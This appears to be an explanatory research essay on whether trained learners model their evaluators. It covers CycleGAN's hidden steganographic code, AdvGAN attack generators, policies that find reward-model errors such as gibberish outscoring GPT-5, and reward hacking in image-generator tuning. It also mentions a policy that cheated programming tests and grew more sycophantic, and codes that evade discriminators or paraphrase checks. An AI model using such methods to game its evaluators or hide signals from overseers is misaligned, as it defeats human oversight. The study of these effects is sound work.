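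Call the photograph-to-map network F and the map-to-photograph network G. For a photograph x and a map y, the *cycle-consistency loss* is

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where the bars mean the sum of absolute differences over all colour values. This loss had ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses.

F's evaluator therefore has two parts, a discriminator that judges whether the map looks real and G, whose reconstruction has to match the original photograph. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches a map m = F(x) is

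g = (the discriminator's gradient at m) − 10 J_Gᵀ s.

Here, s is a list with +1 for every colour value that is too high in the reconstruction and −1 for every one that is too low. J_G is G's Jacobian with respect to the map's values instead of the weights. So every training step gives F some information about how G responds to tiny changes in the map. G trains on the same loss and gets better at reconstructing images from F's maps.

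Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a pair on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. Perfect reconstruction should have been impossible, because a street map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. G could at best fill in plausible details if it had only the visible map to work from.

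### A signal in the blank areas

G's reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, even for photographs that the networks had not trained on. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed only solid grey there, yet G reproduced the dots exactly. Chu and colleagues saw the same effect with nearly every photograph, and with other collections of images.

Amplifying the contrast within small neighbourhoods of the map revealed that the apparently blank areas contained a fine texture that real maps lack. A map of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values. If each could either stay the same or rise by one brightness level out of 256, the texture could carry about 24 kilobytes of hidden data, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with those dimensions.

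To find out what kind of signal it was, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps and measured how much G's output changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels, had nearly the maximum effect, but noise smoothed over two pixels or more had very little. Most of the information about the photograph is therefore in faint variation from one pixel to the next, rather than in the broad shapes that people see as the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

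### Two trees

The noise results show that G is sensitive to faint changes, but they are weaker evidence of how well F's changes fit G. To examine that fit, Chu and colleagues edited a photograph of a grass field to make two copies, each with a tree in a different place. F translated all three images into maps. The researchers subtracted the original's map from each copy's map to isolate the change each tree had caused, Δ′ and Δ″. They then added Δ′ and Δ″ to the original's map and gave the result to G. The reconstruction contained both trees and no unexpected artifacts, although F had never received a photograph with both.

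This works because G is approximately linear for changes this small:

G(m + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(m) + J_G Δ′ + J_G Δ″.

Any smooth function is nearly linear at a small enough scale, so the additivity alone isn't remarkable. But random noise of three brightness levels ruins the picture, while F's faint changes add a tree and leave the rest alone. F must be changing the map in quite particular directions. If G(F(x)) = x for every realistic photograph, differentiating both sides gives

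J_G J_F = I

along the directions in which realistic photographs vary. In other words, when a detail of the photograph changes, F alters the map by a pattern that G converts back into that same detail.

The equation holds separately for each map, and the pattern that encodes a tree can differ from one map to the next. When Chu and colleagues added Δ′ to an entirely different image, G did not always produce a tree and sometimes produced artifacts. The pattern also extended far beyond the tree's surroundings, although G still drew the tree after the researchers masked out the distant pixels.

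So F fits its partner G very precisely, but only around the map it is producing at the time. This is as one would expect, since F received G's gradients only at its own outputs during training.

### An attack that its target makes easier

Chu and colleagues compare the hidden signal to an *adversarial example*, an input on which a network gives a badly wrong answer, usually found by optimizing against that network. To produce such examples deliberately, they picked a target photograph x\*, started from an unrelated map y, and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce ‖G(y) − x\*‖. A change too faint to see was enough to make G output the target from virtually any starting map.

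The cycle-consistency loss has almost the same form, except that the optimization adjusts F's weights instead of a single map. Chu and colleagues therefore describe training as "continually mounting an adversarial attack on G", with F learning to generate the adversarial maps. G is also trained to reduce the loss, so it may be becoming easier to attack, which would help F. Supporting this, Chu and colleagues found that the deliberate attack needed ever smaller changes to the map as training went on.

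"Attack" describes the optimization well but is slightly misleading about the result, because the signal lowers the loss of both translators, while an ordinary attack raises its target's loss. The discriminator is the network that fails to detect the signal. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that the discriminator is never given a real and a generated image of the same content, which may make the signal too hard to detect.

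In a toy version, a photograph is two numbers, a whole number for the position of a road and a number between −1 and 1 for the colour of a roof. A map is one number, which is always whole in real maps. F adds a hundredth of the colour to the position, so the photograph (5, 0.7) becomes the map 5.007. G rounds the map to recover the 5, then multiplies the remainder by 100 to recover the 0.7. If F instead adds a thousandth and G multiplies by 1,000, the map becomes 5.0007, which looks more like a real one. But noise of 0.001 in the map now shifts the recovered colour by 1 instead of 0.1. Making G more sensitive lets F hide the signal better, so both changes help satisfy the joint objective.

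The toy also shows that the code is arbitrary. Another pair could subtract the hundredth instead of adding it, multiply by −100 to decode, and reconstruct just as exactly. If the second pair's G received 5.007 from the first pair's F, it would recover the road correctly but give the colour as −0.7 instead of 0.7.

### Codes in other jointly trained networks

Bashkirova and colleagues found hidden signals in all three cycle-consistent translators they tested. In one, a network that labels the objects in video-game frames marked a car as building and tree, yet its partner still reconstructed the car perfectly. To measure the hidden signals' effect, they replaced each pixel of the label map with the nearest colour from the official palette, which removes faint variation. This raised CycleGAN's reconstruction error by 27.4. When they had added noise to the maps during training, so that the networks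 couldn't rely on a faint signal, the error rose by only 9.2.

A hidden signal also appeared when the task didn't require one. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn images of one actor into images of another performing the same action, so that each image had exactly one counterpart. The reconstructions were still highly sensitive to noise. Training with noise made them much less sensitive and also cut the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the hidden signal. A hidden code may be easier to learn than the correct translation.

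When one kind of image really does lack information found in the other, removing the code makes the networks' task impossible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, give the example of place names, which appear on maps but not in satellite images. A translator can restore the names only if its partner hid them somewhere. Their system adds noise to block the hidden signal and passes the unmatched content through a separate, explicit channel. Chu and colleagues had similarly suggested adding a fourth image channel for the extra information.

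The same kind of co-adaptation occurs in systems meant to explain a network's decisions. In one common design, a selector picks out the important parts of an input and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained such a pair on handwritten digits and let the selector reveal only one pixel. The predictor still identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel carries little information about a digit, but the selector had access to the whole image and could encode the answer in its choice of pixel. As a remedy, they evaluate the selections with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels, which has had no chance to learn the code.

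Both of these pairs passed images or parts of images, whereas *natural language autoencoders* pass text. A verbalizer describes a language model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and a reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer using only a score as feedback from its partner. They found little evidence of a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. However, they had first trained both networks on ordinary summaries. In early experiments without that step, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

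Paraphrasing would expose a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that uses false statements as symbols, because a paraphrase keeps the statement. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of the second kind in small synthetic experiments where the truth of every statement was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the proportion of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

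There is weaker evidence of the same thing in a real language model. The blog post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a pair initially trained on deliberately false descriptions. This pair ended up recovering 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for a normal pair, while 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. About 92% of the normal pair's claims were implausible too. The false descriptions may have worked as a code, but they also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which the post suggests could account for much of the reconstruction.

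### Whether the code is a model of the partner

F probably passes the dependence test. Chu and colleagues didn't compare the codes of different pairs, but Dingeto's swap suggests that such codes are specific to each pair. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), an experiment with agents that learned to exchange messages in a game, suggests the same. Each pair developed its own idiolect, and an agent that played against itself could not fully interpret its own messages. It had learned to send messages that fitted its partner's way of interpreting them, not its own.

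F does better on recoverability than the generator of an ordinary GAN. An outsider who has F and knows that the reconstructions are nearly exact can predict that G will turn any of F's maps back into the photograph F started from, and can then calculate the reconstruction part of the score. This information is specific to G, just as the map 5.007 in the toy example fits a partner that multiplies by 100 and not one that multiplies by −100. But it covers only F's own maps, and F offers little help in predicting how G would treat a map with added noise or one drawn by a human cartographer.

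The internal use test requires a quantity that tracks the score, and there is no sign of one in F. The hidden signal strongly affects the score, but it varies with the content of the photograph, while the score hardly varies once nearly every map reconstructs well. Like a GAN generator, F also has no obvious use for an estimate of the score. Chu and colleagues did not examine F's internal activity, so it remains a guess that F has no such quantity. F can't be sensitive to beliefs about its evaluator, because its only input is a photograph. If engineers replaced G with a different network, F would keep producing the old code until someone retrained it.

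*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a selector that chooses a piece of text because it "knows" how the predictor will react. The word seems to need quotation marks for F as well. A locksmith could work out the heights of a lock's pins by measuring its key, but the key doesn't predict anything. F does more, because it calculates a new pattern for each photograph, including photographs it has never seen. Over the range of its own maps, F works as an inverse of G, because it takes the photograph that G should produce and computes an input that makes G produce it. It is reasonable to call this an implicit model of G, though it is a model of how G decodes maps, not of the score.

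It is harder to say how much of this F learned from G. If F's code in the toy example never changes and only G trains, G will learn to multiply by 100 and the two will match perfectly, although F has learned nothing about G. The finished pair can be identical if G is fixed and F does all the learning. In CycleGAN both networks adapted, and the shrinking size of the deliberate attack suggests that G's share of the adaptation was substantial. One can be sure that the learner did all the adapting only if the evaluator was frozen.

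## Learners trained to find a frozen evaluator's errors

Since 2017, researchers have trained learners to find the errors of evaluators that stay fixed during training, at first image classifiers and later the reward models that rate chatbots' answers. In ordinary training, a chatbot that earns high scores with good answers may have learned about its evaluator, or only what a good answer is. These experiments avoid that ambiguity, because knowing what a good answer is wouldn't help a chatbot find the bad answers that a particular evaluator overrates.

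### Searching for errors and storing them

An adversarial example for an image classifier is usually an ordinary picture with a change that a person would hardly notice. *NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024) shows a photograph that a well-known classifier labels an electric fan with 99.7% confidence. After a faint change to the pixels, the classifier labels it an hourglass with 100% confidence.

Attackers usually find such a picture by following the classifier's gradient, as in the deliberate attack on CycleGAN's translator. Each search produces one altered picture, and the attacker must compute new gradients for the next. The same is possible with text. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a reward model's scores to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model misjudges, without training an attacker.

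A search can query the evaluator directly, so it doesn't need a stored model of it. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) replaced the search with a network that alters any picture in one pass. After training, this network runs without the classifier it was trained to fool, so whatever a search would have computed from the classifier has to come from the network's weights.

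A perfect attacker may need to store very little about its evaluator, and how much depends on the constraints of the attack. Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, and the evaluator is the linear one from the first toy example, w = (2, −1). The best attack lowers the first coordinate by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε at every point. A trained attacker therefore has to store only two signs, minus and plus. An outsider who reads them learns the signs of w's coordinates but not their sizes, since (1, −50) would have produced the same attacker. If the limit is on straight-line distance instead, the best change points along −w, and the outsider can recover w up to a positive factor.

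An attacker network only needs to find some change that gets a picture mislabelled, and there are usually many. To always find the best small change, it would have to reproduce the direction of the classifier's gradient on every picture. That would amount to a detailed model of the classifier, because a real classifier's gradient varies from picture to picture.

### What AdvGAN's generator retains

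*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, the best-known network of this kind. Its generator takes a picture x and outputs a small change G(x). The loss has three terms, which measure how far the frozen classifier is from giving the wrong label the attacker wants, how easily a discriminator can tell the altered picture from a real one, and how large the change is. The generator receives gradients from both the classifier and the discriminator.

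The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.3% of the altered pictures of handwritten digits. The rate was 99.3% for one classifier of small colour photographs and 100% for a classifier of larger ones, which was tested on 100 pictures. When people saw an altered larger photograph next to the original, they picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. The generator altered 1,000 pictures in less than a hundredth of a second, while a thorough search took more than three hours.

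For each new picture, the generator's weights only have to produce a change that moves the picture into the wrong class. They need not supply the classifier's score for that picture, or anything about pictures unlike those in training. The change might hardly depend on the picture at all, if one fixed change works on most pictures, as it does for the linear toy. The success rates alone don't show how much it depends on the picture, but this could be tested by adding to each picture the change that the generator made for a different one. If the classifier were fooled just as often, the generator would have stored little more than a pattern. If the success rate collapsed, the generator would have to be computing something about how the classifier responds near each picture.

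Baluja and Fischer gave their networks the harder task of moving the attacker's label to first place in the classifier's ranking while leaving the order of the other labels unchanged. In about 97% of the successful cases, the original label came second. This is weaker evidence of fine control over the classifier than it seems, because a picture of a 3 changed just enough to be classified as a 7 will usually have 3 in second place anyway.

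Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose gradients they could not compute. They trained a copy on the classifier's outputs, then trained the generator using the copy's gradients. The copy is an explicit model of the evaluator within the training procedure, like the critic in actor-critic learning.

The copy's quality made a large difference. With a copy trained once, on ordinary pictures, the generator fooled three digit classifiers 31%, 67% and 87% of the time, with the highest rate on the classifier whose architecture the copy shared. It fooled two photograph classifiers only 10% and 13% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues kept retraining the copy on the original classifier's responses to the generator's latest outputs, success rose to between 90% and 94% on digits and to about 80% on photographs. So a model that agrees with an evaluator on ordinary inputs can still be a poor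 guide to the evaluator's errors.

### Errors that evaluators share

A generator that fools its own classifier may also fool others, which is why the specificity check is needed. In the linear toy example, the attack that lowers the original evaluator's score by 3ε also lowers the score of the rival evaluator, w = (2, 1), by ε. A third of the effect carries over because both scores increase with the first coordinate.

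*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives an explanation of this kind for real classifiers. Pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label, although people don't use them and a small change to the picture can reverse them. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that exploits them in one classifier often fools another. If this explanation is right, a generator whose outputs fool many classifiers has mostly learned features of the data.

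Baluja and Fischer's results suggest the opposite. They trained five digit classifiers on the same data, all between 98.5% and 99.1% accurate. Attacker networks trained against one of these classifiers fooled it 82.5% of the time, but fooled another with the same architecture and different random starting weights only 15.7% of the time. Most of what the attackers had learned was therefore specific to one set of weights.

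Xie and colleagues later tested AdvGAN generators on six classifiers and found a more mixed picture:

| Pictures | Classifier used in training | Success on it | Success on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Baluja and Fischer) | Small network | 82.5% | 7.7–28.9% |
| Clothing (Xie and colleagues) | VGG16 | 98.7% | 29.2–73.2% |
| Clothing (Xie and colleagues) | ResNet34 | 97.1% | 40.0–72.4% |
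| Photographs (Xie and colleagues) | VGG16 | 97.5% | 34.7–92.6% |
| Photographs (Xie and colleagues) | ResNet34 | 86.9% | 81.1–87.6% |

On photographs, the generator trained against VGG16 fooled VGG19, a close relative, nearly as often, but fooled the four unrelated classifiers less than half the time. The generator trained against ResNet34 fooled every classifier about equally often, so it would be hard to tell from its outputs alone which classifier it was trained against. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four AdvGAN generators on larger photographs. Two of them fooled some other classifier more often than the one they were trained against, though AdvGAN did poorly overall in that test.

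The digit attackers had to produce a chosen label, whereas Xie and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. They also allowed fairly large changes, so some of the transfer may simply come from damage to the image. Transfer also depends on the training settings. Xie and colleagues trained their own variant of AdvGAN against VGG16 under a tighter limit on the size of the change, then tested it under the usual limit. Its success rate on ResNet34 rose from 46% to 71%, while its success rate on VGG16 hardly changed. Training against the same evaluator can therefore produce a learner that relies mostly on errors specific to that evaluator or one that relies more on errors the evaluator shares with others.

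AdvGAN's success also fell to between 6% and 29% when Xiao and colleagues retrained the classifiers to resist adversarial examples. This is weaker evidence that the attacks are specific to one classifier, because such retraining protects a classifier against small input changes in general.

### Bad answers that reward models rate highly

Language models usually learn from an evaluator's scores alone, without its gradient, but this is little handicap in finding the evaluator's errors. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected answers until a reward model scored them above the preferred ones. A search guided by the reward model's gradient succeeded in 95% of cases, after an average of 94 edits. A search that used only scores and took its word swaps from a language model succeeded in 99% of cases, after an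 average of 49 edits.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to find a target reward model's errors. The policy receives one number per answer, which is high when the target rates the answer well and a second reward model rates it badly. This disagreement is meant to indicate that the answer is poor. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target rated the policy's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

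When people judged the results, the attack succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases against three leading reward models. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on the target's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. These policies succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. In a simulated version of the experiment, such a policy's answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So a learner that simply follows its evaluator doesn't necessarily end up concentrated on the evaluator's worst errors, at least with this amount of training.

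Of the three target reward models, one overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the last overrated answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to the first model and not at all between the other two, which both came from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. This is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks, because part of the result follows from the design. The policy that attacked the larger Nemotron model had the smaller one as its second reward model, so its training rewarded it for answers that the smaller one scored low. The smaller model's attacker trained with a different second model, so its failure to transfer to the larger one is more informative.

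*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the design also misses errors that both reward models make. Reward models trained on similar data may all overrate flattery or length, and a policy rewarded for disagreement between them gets no reward for exploiting a bias they share. Pathmanathan and Huang provide some evidence that errors specific to one reward model exist too. Methods that did not take the particular reward model into account, such as random edits, found bad answers that it overrated but largely failed to find good answers that it underrated.

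Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used no second reward model. Their policy received only the target's score, and the set-up let it produce text outside natural language. They trained it on 10,000 prompts and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. The target was a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. They ran two versions of the attack:

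| Text | Mean score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Trained policy, version A | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Trained policy, version B | 43.8 | 100% |

The winning responses were repeated fragments in several languages and did not answer the prompts. Against a reward model built on a different language model, the two versions beat GPT-5's answers 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

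Random text scored far below GPT-5's answers, and in version B the policy's own responses averaged −18 before training, so the policy could not have succeeded just by writing strangely. It needed thousands of scores from this evaluator to find the nonsense that gets high scores. Knowing what makes a good answer could not have led the policy to that nonsense, so this is an unusually clear case of a learner that acquired information about its evaluator and none about what the evaluator was supposed to measure. It is less clear that the information is specific to one reward model, because Zhang and colleagues did not test whether nonsense that scores highly with one would also score highly with the other.

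### Policies trained on hardened reward models

Ordinary training doesn't aim to attack the evaluator, but the policy may still pick up some of the evaluator's errors. One way to test this is to remove many of those errors before training and see whether the resulting policy differs. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models not to raise their scores when someone corrupts an answer, for example with typos or an unrelated sentence. They then trained chatbots on these hardened reward models and on an ordinary one, using only scores as feedback and four answers per prompt.

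The chatbots trained on hardened reward models drifted less from the reference model, and the more strongly hardened version produced the least drift. An AI judge also preferred their answers, choosing them about 46% of the time and the ordinary chatbot's answers 39% to 43% of the time, depending on the settings. The rest were ties. The differences are small but statistically significant.

Better judgment of ordinary answers probably doesn't explain these results. The more strongly hardened reward model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting people's preferences in held-out comparisons, yet the chatbot trained on it still won. Tamber and colleagues also put all the reward models' scores on a common scale, so smaller rewards alone don't explain the lower drift. More likely, some of an ordinary chatbot's drift comes from its evaluator's errors. This is evidence that a learner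 depends on those errors, since evaluators with similar preferences but different errors produced different learners.

Bukharin and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding about 1,000 of Adv-RM's answers to a reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. Chatbots trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. After two rounds, Adv-RM could no longer find errors in the reward model.

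A search that could make up to 512 edits still found errors in Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models in 63% to 97% of cases. The errors were also of distinct kinds. Training a reward model against typos and swapped words barely reduced its weakness to inserted sentences, while training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness.

### A few tricks or a map of the errors

Suppose the canteen's taster gives ten out of ten to any soup in a blue bowl. A recipe card with the instruction "use a blue bowl" will earn top marks even for bad soup. The instruction reflects a fact about this taster that has nothing to do with soup, but it doesn't help predict the taster's other mistakes.

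The gibberish policy might contain no more than that. If one nonsense response beat GPT-5 on every prompt, the eight-billion-weight policy would need to store only that response, which is at most 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so the response would take up about 4 kilobytes, or less because it is repetitive. The policy could then contain less information about its evaluator than a page or two of text does.

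Several results support this reading. In version B, the lowest and highest of the eight scores for a prompt averaged 42.8 and 44.5, as one would expect if the responses were nearly alike. Bukharin and colleagues describe Adv-RM's answers as not very diverse, and found that adding more than about 1,000 of them made the resulting chatbots worse. In version A, the gibberish responses scored over 30 at their full 2,048 tokens but only about 7 when cut to 1,792. The policy had received scores only for whole responses, and it evidently learned little about the value of their parts.

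Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a frozen reward model on programming tasks, where it could cheat the tests instead of solving the problem. The policy also became 22.5% more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, although nothing had rewarded it for that. This is harder to explain with fixed tricks. Perhaps the policy had learned in general what its evaluator would accept. It is at least as plausible that training strengthened a general tendency to please or to cheat, which the language model had already picked up from its pretraining text. In that case, the behaviour would have spread to new tasks without the policy learning anything new about the evaluator.

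As with AdvGAN, a simple first check would be to swap responses between prompts. If a nonsense response written for one prompt scores just as well when paired with another, the policy has found a response that works across prompts and doesn't need a model of how the evaluator treats each one.

A stricter test would use evaluator errors that the learner's own outputs never triggered. Researchers could find these errors with searches that don't involve the learner, and pair each overrated answer with an equally bad one that the evaluator scores correctly. They would then check whether reward training had raised the learner's probability of the overrated answer more than that of its partner. If the learner had picked up only a few exploits, it should favor the overrated answer no more often than chance on other errors. If it had acquired a model of the evaluator, it should usually favor the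 overrated answer, even on kinds of error absent from its own outputs. Repeating the test with another reward model's errors would show how much of that model was specific to this evaluator. None of these studies included such a test.

A learner could fail this test and still have a map of the evaluator's errors, because the probabilities it assigns to text it never writes may not reflect everything it computes. Researchers could also retrain the evaluator so that the known trick no longer works, resume the learner's training, and count how many attempts it needs to find the next error. If it needs far fewer than a fresh copy of the reference model, it had stored something beyond the trick. The comparison should include a learner trained against a different reward model, since practice at writing nonsense might help against any evaluator.

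## Image generators tuned on a reward model's gradient

Researchers built the attack networks and the gibberish policy to exploit an evaluator, but developers who tune an image generator on a reward model want better pictures, so any exploitation is accidental. They can also pass the reward model's gradient directly into the generator, because a picture, unlike text, can change by small amounts.

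### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. A diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes it over several dozen steps. At step t the noisy picture x_t is a blend of α_t parts clean picture and σ_t parts noise, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1. The network receives x_t, the prompt and the step number, and predicts the noise ε. Subtracting that prediction gives a guess at the clean picture,

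x̂ = (x_t − σ_t ε) / α_t.

Early guesses are blurry, so the program doesn't stop there. It mixes a smaller amount of the predicted noise back in,

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂ + σ_{t−1} ε,

and runs the network again. Suppose one pixel has the value 1.0 when α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6, and the network predicts noise of 0.5. The guess is (1.0 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.875. If the next step has α = 0.96 and σ = 0.28, the pixel becomes 0.84 + 0.14 = 0.98. At the last step σ reaches zero and the guess is the finished picture. Many models do all this on a compressed version of the picture, called a *latent*, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

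### Passing the gradient back through the steps

Every operation a diffusion model uses to generate an image is differentiable. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, therefore scores the finished picture with a reward model and passes the gradient back through the decoder and all 50 denoising steps to the generator's weights. This takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can grow uncontrollably over so many steps. Clark and colleagues got higher scores from the same number of training steps when they passed the gradient back through only the last few denoising steps. Using only the final denoising step gave the best score for the computation spent.

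In that case the chain rule is short. The finished picture is (x_1 − σ_1 ε)/α_1, so if g is the reward model's gradient at the picture and J is the Jacobian of the noise prediction with respect to the weights, the gradient for the weights is

−(σ_1/α_1) Jᵀ g.

The calculation treats x_1 as fixed, so it leaves out the weights' influence on the 49 steps that produce it. But the same weights denoise at every step, so a change learned at the last step can alter all the others.

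ReFL, which appeared in 2023 alongside a reward model called ImageReward, stops denoising early. It picks a random step near the end (one of the last 20 in Clark and colleagues' version), predicts the final image x̂ directly from that step, scores x̂, and sends the gradient back through that single prediction. The reward model therefore scores slightly unfinished images. If ReFL always picked the last step, it would be identical to one-step DRaFT.

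### Learning from the score alone

DDPO and Flow-GRPO tune the same kind of generator without the gradient. They use a version of the sampler that adds a little fresh randomness at each step, so every x_{t−1} is a random draw whose probability the program can calculate. The evaluator gives one number for the finished picture. DDPO then makes every draw on the path to that picture more or less likely, according to the same advantage A:

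Δθ = η A [∇log p(x_{T−1} | x_T) + … + ∇log p(x_0 | x_1)].

Flow-GRPO generates a group of pictures for each prompt and calculates each picture's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It also limits how much one update can change any sample's probability, and developers can add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model drifts from the reference model.

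Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how widely the evaluator's scores are spread. If half of a group scores 0.2 and the other half 1.0, the advantages are −1 and +1. They are the same if the halves score 0.700 and 0.702. An evaluator whose scores were ten times as spread out would therefore train the same generator. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that the division also harms picture quality, because it turns meaningless differences between similar pictures into strong training signals. Leaving it out reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

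### How the pictures go wrong

Clark and colleagues trained generators on the names of 45 common animals, using a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. At first the pictures improved. With further training, each method they tried ended up producing nearly the same high-scoring picture. When they instead used Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, the results became more colourful and less like photographs.

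Training on scores alone has similar faults. He and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with a text-reading program grading the results. After 600 training steps, accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures had become noisy, with blurred backgrounds and rippling edges. Diversity, a measure of how much pictures for the same prompt differ, fell from 21.8 to 18.2. When the generator was instead trained on scores from GenEval, a program that checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and diversity fell to 15.6. HPSv3, a newer preference model not used in the training, gave the original generator 9.70, the text-trained one 8.11 and the object-trained one 6.73.

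*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a generator's faults depended on the evaluator it was tuned on. Generators tuned on preference scores settled into recurring styles and colours. Those tuned on GenEval drew the requested objects but left out or simplified the background, which GenEval doesn't grade.

### Three evaluators and one blind spot

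Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared evaluators more systematically. Their learner was Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of denoising it, and they trained it on scores alone for about 3,000 steps. One version learned from HPS and another from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present. A third learned from ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and a fourth from HPS and the detector together. Throughout training, they tracked these scores and five others that no version was trained on.

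Each version mainly improved its own evaluator's score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for correct objects and arrangement. Training on the detector or the ORM had the reverse effect. The HPS version produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The detector and ORM versions produced simple scenes with one object in the centre. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier progress, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

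All four versions also produced impossible shapes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether such faults lower the evaluators' scores, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair shared a prompt, and only one of its pictures had visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean picture in only 42% of pairs.

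Random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57% on 202 pairs, so these figures mean that artefacts have little consistent effect on HPS scores. The generator trained on HPS probably didn't learn to add extra limbs for a higher score. More likely, HPS didn't penalise them, or they came along with changes that it did reward. Oversaturation is different because HPS tends to rate vivid pictures highly. Someone trying to reconstruct HPS from the tuned generator's pictures could therefore correctly infer that it favours strong colours, but might also wrongly infer that it favours extra limbs.

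The remedy was another evaluator, ArtifactReward. It prompts a vision-language model with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question using an automatic search and about 200 example pictures. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing reward model.

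Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o rated the realism of the results on a public benchmark, for versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion weights:

| Evaluator used in training | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
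| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, though it often lowered the aesthetic rating (from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small model trained on HPS). Even without it, every evaluator made the small model more realistic than it had been before training, as judged by GPT-4o, but HPS and the detector made the larger model less realistic. A flawed evaluator can still improve a weak generator because it gets a lot right.

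### Penalizing suspicious scores

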